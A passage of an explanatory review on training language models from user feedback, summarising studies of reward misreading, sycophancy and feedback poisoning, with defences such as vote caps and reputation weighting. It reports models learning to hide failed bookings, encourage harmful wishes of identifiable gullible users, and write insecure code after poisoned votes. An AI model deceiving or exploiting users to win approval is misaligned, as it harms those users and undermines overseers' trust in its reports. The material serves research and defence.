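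Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 all nine lives that ran to the end had dropped (a tenth life crashed early). Five more lives with the user's words ran for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14, and finished at 5, with three lives at zero. A life that learned from the true outcome was still at 61 after a year. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect old learning, and scores fell with all four.

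Between 17 and 47% of these models' lessons were failed attempts, which may explain the result, although the self-judging lives with more failed lessons didn't clearly end up worse. Part of the difference from lives judged by the true outcome may also come from extra training. Those lives had no retries, whereas under every other judge the model got a second try after a rejection, and a successful retry went into an extra round of DPO training.

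### Telling thanks from approval

The separate reader was a second small model that never changed during a life, so the learning model couldn't influence how the reader judged it. The reader scored a reaction 100 or 80 for a yes and 20 or 0 for a no. It could also abstain, and then the learning model learned nothing from that attempt. Kongsilp left out a middle score to stop lukewarm reactions from producing weak lessons.

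Kongsilp built three versions:

| Version | What it learned from | How it decides | Scores of its five lives on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The satisfaction labels that trained WildReward | Scores the reaction | 34 to 59 for four lives, 6 for one |
| Second | Labels from a larger model, including for invented polite complaints and sarcasm | Scores the reaction | 55 and 57 for two lives, 0 to 3 for three |
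| Third | New labels, including for invented thanks after failed attempts | Asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is | 53 to 60 for four lives, 0 for one |

The first version's task was easy because its users said plainly whether a purchase was right. For the other two, Kongsilp wrote users who behaved more like people. If the model bought nothing, they gave up about half the time, often politely. One wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second reader scored this 100 with a confidence of 0.92, so the model learned to repeat an attempt in which it had bought nothing.

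The model collapsed in three lives, meaning that it almost stopped buying things. In each of them, it had learned from one to three such messages on the first night. By the next morning it scored between 0 and 3, and it never recovered.

A reader that abstains more often makes fewer of these mistakes. The second version abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.65, a threshold chosen so that it would accept at most 3% of negative reactions in a held-out sample. The 3% limit didn't always hold for unfamiliar tasks. When Kongsilp rebuilt the reader without any examples about booking and ordering, it accepted 8.1% of the negative reactions to those tasks.

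The third version's extra question helped much more. On reactions recorded in the earlier lives, this version misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But Kongsilp designed the third version after seeing the second fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the give-up message above, so this isn't an independent test.

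A larger reader wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, the model that supplied the labels, has about 50 times as many parameters as the reader. It wrote the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks itself, yet it read half of each as approval.

### How a small error grows

Even a low error rate matters when there are many failures to misread. On the first day, the model fails to buy anything on about 24 of its 30 tasks, and about 12 of those users give up. At an error rate of 15.8%, the second reader would accept about two of these 12 failures on the first night. At 1.0%, the third reader would accept about one in every eight lives. The results were close to these estimates. That night, the model learned false lessons in three of the second reader's five lives and in one of the third's.

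The share of bad lessons also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose that it succeeds on a share *s* of its tasks, and that the judge accepts a share *t* of successes and a share *f* of failures. Then

share of failures among lessons = (1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *st*).

Suppose a model learns from the attempts a judge accepts, and the judge accepts half of all successes and 3% of failures. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, fewer than 1% of the accepted attempts are failures. That share rises to 19% at a 20% success rate and to 75% at a 2% success rate. A worse model therefore learns from a larger share of failures under the same judge, which can make it worse still.

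Kongsilp's main statistic is the rank correlation between the share of failures among a life's lessons in the first 14 days and its exam score on day 14. Across 97 WebShop lives, the correlation was −0.81, so lives with more bad lessons scored lower. Without the lives judged by the true outcome, it was −0.61. But bad lessons are partly a result of collapse, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a life that has already collapsed produces almost nothing except failures.

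The first night is better evidence, because every model starts it with about the same ability. Seven of the 20 lives that used a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. A reader supplied at most six lessons on the first night, so one false lesson could be most of what the model trained on. A developer could reduce this risk by waiting until there are enough lessons to outweigh a mistake, but in Kongsilp's trial, two of five lives still collapsed when the model trained only after collecting five new lessons and longer attempts no longer counted for more.

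Abstaining also has a downside. After two weeks, the third reader's four good lives were near the level of lives judged by the true outcome, but they fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failures. However, they received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for lives judged by the true outcome, because the reader accepted only 10 to 13% of the model's good attempts.

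Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. Scarcity alone may not explain it, since the first reader's lives kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. The training schedule may have contributed, since it ran at least ten steps a night and may have repeated the same few examples too often. The retries and DPO could also have contributed. A life judged by the true outcome but limited to two lessons a day would help separate these explanations.

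### Sincere thanks for failed tasks

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. To see what happens when users don't know this, Kongsilp moved the model to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which it acts as a customer service agent and changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers.

The third reader correctly judged that these customers were sincerely grateful, but they were often grateful for work the agent had got wrong, such as when it charged the wrong payment method. In the lives that followed, 80% of the accepted conversations were failures.

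The damage was clearest in a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks it practised. Its success rate on them fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days of learning from reactions, but rose from 28% to 35% when it learned from the true outcome. The 0.6-billion-parameter model hardly changed on the tasks it practised. Each condition had only three lives.

Before any of this training, the reader had found approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, so approval was a useful sign of success. In airline conversations, it had found approval after only 6% of successes but 30% of failures, so approval was misleading. This is probably because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse, and customers seldom thank an agent for refusing. Meta's heart reactions had the same weakness.

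When the models learned from the true outcome, about three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model's success rate on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. A developer who keeps only successes may therefore narrow a model to what it already does well, even with perfect feedback.

Real people also approve of failed work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in an earlier version of the benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The participants judged the task successful 70.6% of the time when the final database was wrong, even though the chat window showed them some of the agent's tool use. They also judged a third of the tasks that passed the database check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The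 check has known errors, so it was wrong in some of these disagreements. Even so, the participants' approval was a very poor indicator of whether the database was correct.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

With enough training, a model can learn to cause users' mistakes as well as benefit from them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. The paper appeared in November 2024, before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update made the risk familiar. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and another model rated them from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, then repeated the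 process with the new version.

They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Supporting the wish | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To report a completed booking, or to talk the user out of it |
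| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreeing | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem thought of selling medication from her workplace, and the trained model called the plan "clever." Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to behave harmfully.

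The ratings came from users who would reward such answers, and the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. In the booking setting, though, the users didn't need to be unusually gullible, because anyone who can't see the error message might thank the assistant for a ticket it never booked.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

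Most people would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging an addiction in a therapy-style chat, so Williams and colleagues made only some users gameable. The model could get positive feedback from these users by harmful means, while the rest rated sound advice higher. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and continued to behave well with nearly everyone else.

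It could do this because it could tell the groups apart. Suppose that a harmful answer raises the reward by *g* with a gameable user and lowers it by *c* with anyone else. If *q* is the probability that the user is gameable, given everything the model can see, the average change in reward is

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*,

which is positive when *q* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* and *c* are equal, the harmful answer pays off only when *q* is above 50%.

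A model that knows nothing about its users has to treat them all alike, so *q* is 2%, the harmful answer loses reward on average, and training suppresses it. But if the model sees a detail that appears in 90% of gameable users' profiles and 1% of other people's, then by Bayes' rule *q* rises to 65% for users with that detail, and training favours the harmful answer for them. The honest majority's ratings can't correct this, because those users are rating different answers.

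In the main experiment, the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others only in an arbitrary detail. They mentioned red things, such as a lucky red armband, instead of blue ones. The model learned to exploit this difference even faster than the one in the main experiment. The researchers suggest this may be because a description such as "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.

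Removing the profile doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another trial, both kinds of user opened with identical messages and revealed which kind they were only as the conversation went on. The model ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Without a profile, it distinguished the two less precisely, so it also behaved harmfully toward some people who would have rated honest advice more highly.

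Personalisation depends on the same ability. If a system can learn from a persona that one user likes short answers, it can learn in the same way that another likes to hear that their gambling will pay off. A developer can limit the risk by letting the model use profiles when it answers but not rewarding it for users' approval. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate adapter on each person's ratings would make the problem worse, since it would tailor a model to individuals even more closely.

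Two years later, models could use a customer's weaknesses without any such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles as a reason to accept the worse option. The researchers measured this by sending each model pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as one about whether money was tight. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the share of exploitative answers by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal. These models were following an instruction rather than seeking approval, but the experiment suggests that training that rewards exploiting people would build on a skill models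 already have.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. In the therapy-style chats, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at catching the problem because their questions didn't contain the details that triggered the model's harmful answers. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

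The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from making them. It might ask, for instance, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these conversations, even though it was told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users would have discovered a false booking at the airport, but those who decide not to travel never learn that the tool failed.

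Cursor's Composer similarly learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. In both cases, training blocked one way to earn a good reward but left another open. A filter also has trouble with borderline cases. In the therapy-style chats, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the milder ones that passed.

A better check could build on the matched messages that Jiang and colleagues used. A developer could send the same request with many different profiles and look for differences in the responses that the request doesn't justify. This would catch a model that encourages only people who mention red armbands, provided someone thinks to vary that detail. Drawing the profiles from the training data would make them more likely to include the right details.

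### Would real users teach the same lessons?

All the users in both sets of simulations were software, and the results depend on how that software behaves. In WebShop, for example, Kongsilp set how often users give up after a failed attempt. If they gave up a tenth of the time rather than half, the second reader would accept about 0.4 false lessons on the first night instead of two, and more lives would probably survive.

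Real customers may well be less polite than simulated ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for real people. Agents also did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, who gave less information at once and complained sooner. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers stayed interested where real customers lost interest.

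In another respect, simulated users are too demanding. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* compared a GPT-based simulator with the people whose conversations it continued. When an assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim, the simulator objected 58% of the time and the real users 12%. The simulator had information that the person it was playing lacked, and it sometimes corrected that person's own claim. Its feedback would therefore flag errors that real users leave unchallenged, which would make learning from feedback look safer than it is.

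These biases have opposite effects, so we can't tell whether the simulations exaggerate the danger. They also vary between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers predicted an agent's success with speakers of Standard American English to within about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A system that interprets users' reactions could therefore be much less accurate for some people than for others if it is tested only on simulated users.

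Model size also matters. In WebShop, Kongsilp's small model learned little more than to finish the purchase, and its purchases matched the requests no better after training than before. Such a simple habit may be unusually easy both to destroy and to teach with a few examples. A larger model would start with the habit and might judge its own work better, but it could also find subtler ways to earn approval. Greater size also gives no protection when the user cannot see the mistake.

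### Ratings given before the outcome

Users can report only what they can observe. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects training. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the user rates a successful installation 1 and a failed one 0. If the installation fails and the assistant shows the error message, it gets a rating of 0. If it hides the message, and the user then thinks there is a probability *b* that the installation worked, it gets a rating of *b*. Hiding the failure therefore gets a higher rating whenever *b* is above zero, even if the user is quite suspicious.

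Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings produces a model worse than the best possible one, that model has at least one of two faults. Either it makes its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or it makes the work worse by putting effort into impressing the user, which they call overjustification. More ratings don't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. The ratings would be right on average if users reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves, but no real user does.

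A more practical remedy is to ask users for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, while the simulated customers knew only what the assistant told them. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value they got from their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

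The researchers then showed customers a simulated outcome before asking for the rating, such as whether the television had the feature they wanted. Satisfaction and value now both rose. The model that simulated the outcome wasn't given the conversation, so the assistant couldn't improve its rating with a false claim. In a separate study with real participants, the assistant trained this way also gave better results than the one trained on immediate ratings.

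A deployed product could use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, such as a returned purchase, a cancelled booking or an edit the programmer later undoes. Kongsilp suggests something similar, since a polite customer who gives up still hasn't bought anything. These signals arrive late, if at all. A shopper will notice within days that a television isn't 8K, but someone an assistant encouraged to keep gambling may blame the losses on bad luck. Waiting doesn't help if the assistant has changed the person's beliefs, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.

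## Experiments on deliberate manipulation of feedback

The simulated users in the last section gave bad feedback because they were mistaken, polite or easily swayed. Some real users deliberately give false feedback to change what a model learns. This is called feedback poisoning.

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to learn from the people it talked to. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, blaming a coordinated attack. Many of Tay's worst tweets came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which makes the case weaker evidence about learning.

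*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

### Helpers and trolls

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, partly to study how it could learn from visitors. Visitors could give each message a thumbs up or down. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The researchers also noticed that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others, which suggested judging users as well as individual messages.

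*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a small model trained to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The researchers used real messages but invented the users, each of whom labelled about ten messages. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The researchers looked for suspicious labels by training models on part of the data and comparing the models' predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the prediction, all labels from users who disagreed too often, or both. The table shows the final model's error rate on clean test data.

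| What the researchers removed | Honest users only | Half trolls, who mostly give wrong labels | Half trolls, who label subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll labels, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the labels it discarded were bad. Against trolls who submitted only subtle abuse and labelled it safe, removal made things worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the models that checked the labels had probably learned to treat it as safe.

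In a follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues classified about 30% of BlenderBot 3's visitors as adversarial. Their likes were still somewhat informative. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked and 77% of those without a reaction. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Training on filtered data raised the share of good responses from 85.3% to 94.4%, but the data included crowdworkers' judgments as well as users' reactions, so this doesn't show that users' feedback alone would have been enough.

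### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), an MIT study, examined an attacker who is harder to spot than a visitor who insults a chatbot. The attacker was a single user with no special access, who could write prompts and vote on the answers but couldn't write the answers or edit the training data.

The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback. The attacker supplied 200 of them, or 10%. The attacks promoted invented animals, false financial news, and code that turns off a standard security check. For comparison, the researchers simulated an attacker who could write directly into the training data.

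| Planted content | Attacker's access | Model chose it over the correct answer | Model produced it when asked an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Training data | 97% (5% before) | 93% |
| Invented animals | Prompts and votes | 51% or 65%, depending on the method | No: it went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81% (34% before) | No: it went back to its original answers |
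| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack with direct access. It stayed at around 60% after the attack that used only votes.

The evidence that votes can implant false facts is weaker than the multiple-choice results suggest. A model guessing at random would pick the false answer half the time, so 51% looks more like guessing than like having learned the false fact. The false claims about animals appeared in 16% of answers to open questions only after the researchers raised the number of poisoned examples to 5,000 out of 10,000. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, where its effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

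The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary programming answers after just 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than contradict what it knows.

Several assumptions favoured the attacker. One person supplied a tenth of all the feedback, whereas 200 votes would be only 0.02% of the million examples that Meta used for its heart model. Nobody filtered the votes or looked at the conversations behind them. The models were also small, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

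### Why a large user base doesn't dilute an attack

Poisoned votes can affect a model even when they make up a small share of the feedback, as they do in a real product. In a test with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model chose the false answer 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. When the researchers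 fine-tuned an existing model, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

More clean data doesn't help much because most of it concerns other topics. An attacker's votes on a claim about an invented animal each shift the model's weights slightly in the same direction, and ten thousand honest votes on recipes and emails don't counteract that shift. An attack should therefore be hardest on popular topics, where honest users rate the same claims, and easiest on topics that few people ask about.

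Proportions can still matter. If a developer trains on a random 100,000 votes out of ten million, only about two of an attacker's 200 votes will be included. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their attacks. Their attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, which users who can only vote on a model's answers cannot do.

Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by users' votes, has a similar weakness. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that this would take about a thousand votes if the site had no defences. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add protections such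 as logins and tests to block bots.

### Caps and required agreement

The most direct defence is to limit how much any one user can change the model. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user contributes, or giving each additional example less weight.

A cap on votes may still leave one person in control of a topic that nobody else rates. The median, a common way to limit extreme votes, doesn't help there, because the median of one vote is that vote. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solve this by pulling every result toward zero. Their rule chooses the score *z* that minimises

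*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each user's score.

The first term penalizes moving away from zero, and *L* limits how far one person can move the result. If *L* is 5 and only one user scores a claim, the result is 5 whether that user gives it 100 or a million. Three users who all give 100 can move the result to 15. In general, *F* attackers can shift the result by at most *F* × *L*.

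Tournesol, a website where volunteers rate videos, uses a cap of this kind to require agreement. According to *Solidago* (2022), which describes its scoring system, two contributors can raise a video's score to at most 19.6, and the site recommends only videos that score 20 or more. A recommendation therefore requires at least three contributors.

The rule disadvantages honest people with few others to back them up. If only two speakers of a rare language use an assistant and both correct the same bad translation, the rule treats them exactly like two trolls. Allouah and colleagues suspect that some of this disadvantage is unavoidable. They conjecture that when most people rate only a few items, no rule with such a cap can always recover what a majority wants.

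A cap also needs to count people rather than accounts. With a limit of five votes per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to cast 200 votes, and Bursztein reports that criminals routinely buy and sell accounts to get around such limits. Three accounts that agree may belong to one person, or to three people who planned the attack together. Separating ratings from users' identities for privacy, as Anthropic does, makes this harder to check, so a company that does so would have to apply any cap first.

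The guarantee these rules provide also does not fully extend to a language model. It covers the score of each item, but a model generalises across items, so an attacker could spread votes over many related questions and still change how the model answers one of them.

### Reputation

Instead of treating everyone alike, a developer can give more weight to people whose past feedback was reliable. Ordinary users ask their own questions, so there is usually no correct answer to check them against. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by occasionally showing a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, then a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

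1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

An attentiveness of 1 means the user chooses carefully, and 0 means they choose at random. If μ is 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who chooses at random picks it 50% of the time. Twenty choices aren't enough to tell these users apart reliably, since chance often moves the result by 10 percentage points. A hundred choices would usually be enough, but few people rate that many answers.

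The method detects carelessness better than malice. An attacker can vote honestly on ordinary questions, earn a good reputation, and then lie about one subject. The method can also misclassify unusual taste as carelessness, because its main version assumes that all users would prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would lose influence. When this assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest sorting users into groups.

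Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They see this as evidence that inconsistent answers distort the data in a particular direction. But if some groups find the questions more ambiguous, the filter would also reduce those groups' influence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers as one of the choices developers must make, and notes that developers' technical reports often don't fully justify such choices.

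### Checking claims and containing mistakes

Developers can settle some disputes with outside evidence, without having to judge the user. For example, they can run a security scanner on code before rewarding it, or check whether a reported fall in the stock market happened. These checks should work well against the attacks in the MIT study, although the researchers didn't test this. They help less with honest users who know something that reference works don't yet contain, such as a local custom or a road closure that morning. Developers could keep those users' corrections for later instead of discarding them.

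Other filters target suspicious training examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that removing the examples a model predicted worst eliminated many poisoned ones, along with a moderate amount of ordinary data. The model may predict honest reports of rare facts just as poorly. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite training examples, using known-safe ones for reference. This suits harmful instructions better than false headlines, which can look safe.

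A developer can also use each user's feedback to train only that user's own adapter. If an attacker then teaches the model that an invented animal exists, only the attacker sees the false claim. This gives other users the strongest protection, but speakers of the rare language would each have to correct the same translation. It also doesn't stop a model from learning to manipulate the person whose approval it is trained on.

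Shared memory may be a useful compromise. In *Membrane* (2026), an agent consulted a store of lessons about which requests were safe, and a second check removed some doubtful lessons before use. When attackers falsified 20% of new feedback, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Wrongful refusals rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4%, so the attack mostly harmed people with harmless requests.

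Tests before release are the last chance to stop a poisoned update. Cursor already runs such tests, and Bursztein recommends a fixed set of cases that every new version must handle correctly. The nearly unchanged TinyMMLU score shows that a general benchmark isn't enough. Running the old and new models on the same real requests is better because it can reveal a change nobody thought to test for. Even this will miss an attack that targets a rarely asked question or depends on a secret phrase.

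If an attack gets through, the developer can restore the previous version, but this also removes everything that honest users have taught the model since. Keeping a record of which feedback went into each update would let the developer retrain without the attacker's votes. Tests can also disadvantage minorities, because a test set based on what most users expect can lead the developer to reject a correct change that only a few people asked for.

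### Rules that don't reward lying

Some users exaggerate to get their way, without meaning any harm. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 300 and 320 words, and the developer uses the average, 240. The third person can raise the average to 320 by claiming to want 560 words. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 300, and none of the three can bring it closer to their own wish by lying. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting falsely.

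Ordinary preference training isn't strategyproof, meaning that it can reward people for misreporting their preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this is because it combines people's choices in roughly the way a points-based election does. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) prove that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

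With *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the total benefit of the best policy. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Most people are then worse off than under the best policy if everyone else disagrees with that person or if both options are poor.

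To get better results, the proposed method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. This requires that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the model can vary those features independently. The features of real answers often can't be varied independently; for example, a very short answer can't also be complete.

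The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Part of its error bound grows with *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. That may be possible for a small paid panel, but not for millions of users who rarely vote. The median also disadvantages minorities because it ignores how strongly people feel. If 40% of users badly need a feature and 60% slightly dislike it, the result follows the preference of the 60%.

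Another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It treats minorities better in one respect, because a group that makes up 10% of users has a 10% chance of deciding. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example. Lying doesn't help, because it doesn't change anyone's chance of being picked. But an attacker is as likely to be picked as anyone else, so the rule is poorly suited to deciding whether code should be secure.

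A third approach changes raters' influence over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs weights so that raters gain more long-term influence by telling the truth than by lying. This gives people who expect to keep rating a reason to be honest, but it does little to deter someone who creates an account for one attack.

These rules can't make a saboteur's goals harmless. Someone who votes for insecure code because they want the model to write it is reporting a true preference, so removing the reward for lying doesn't change their vote.
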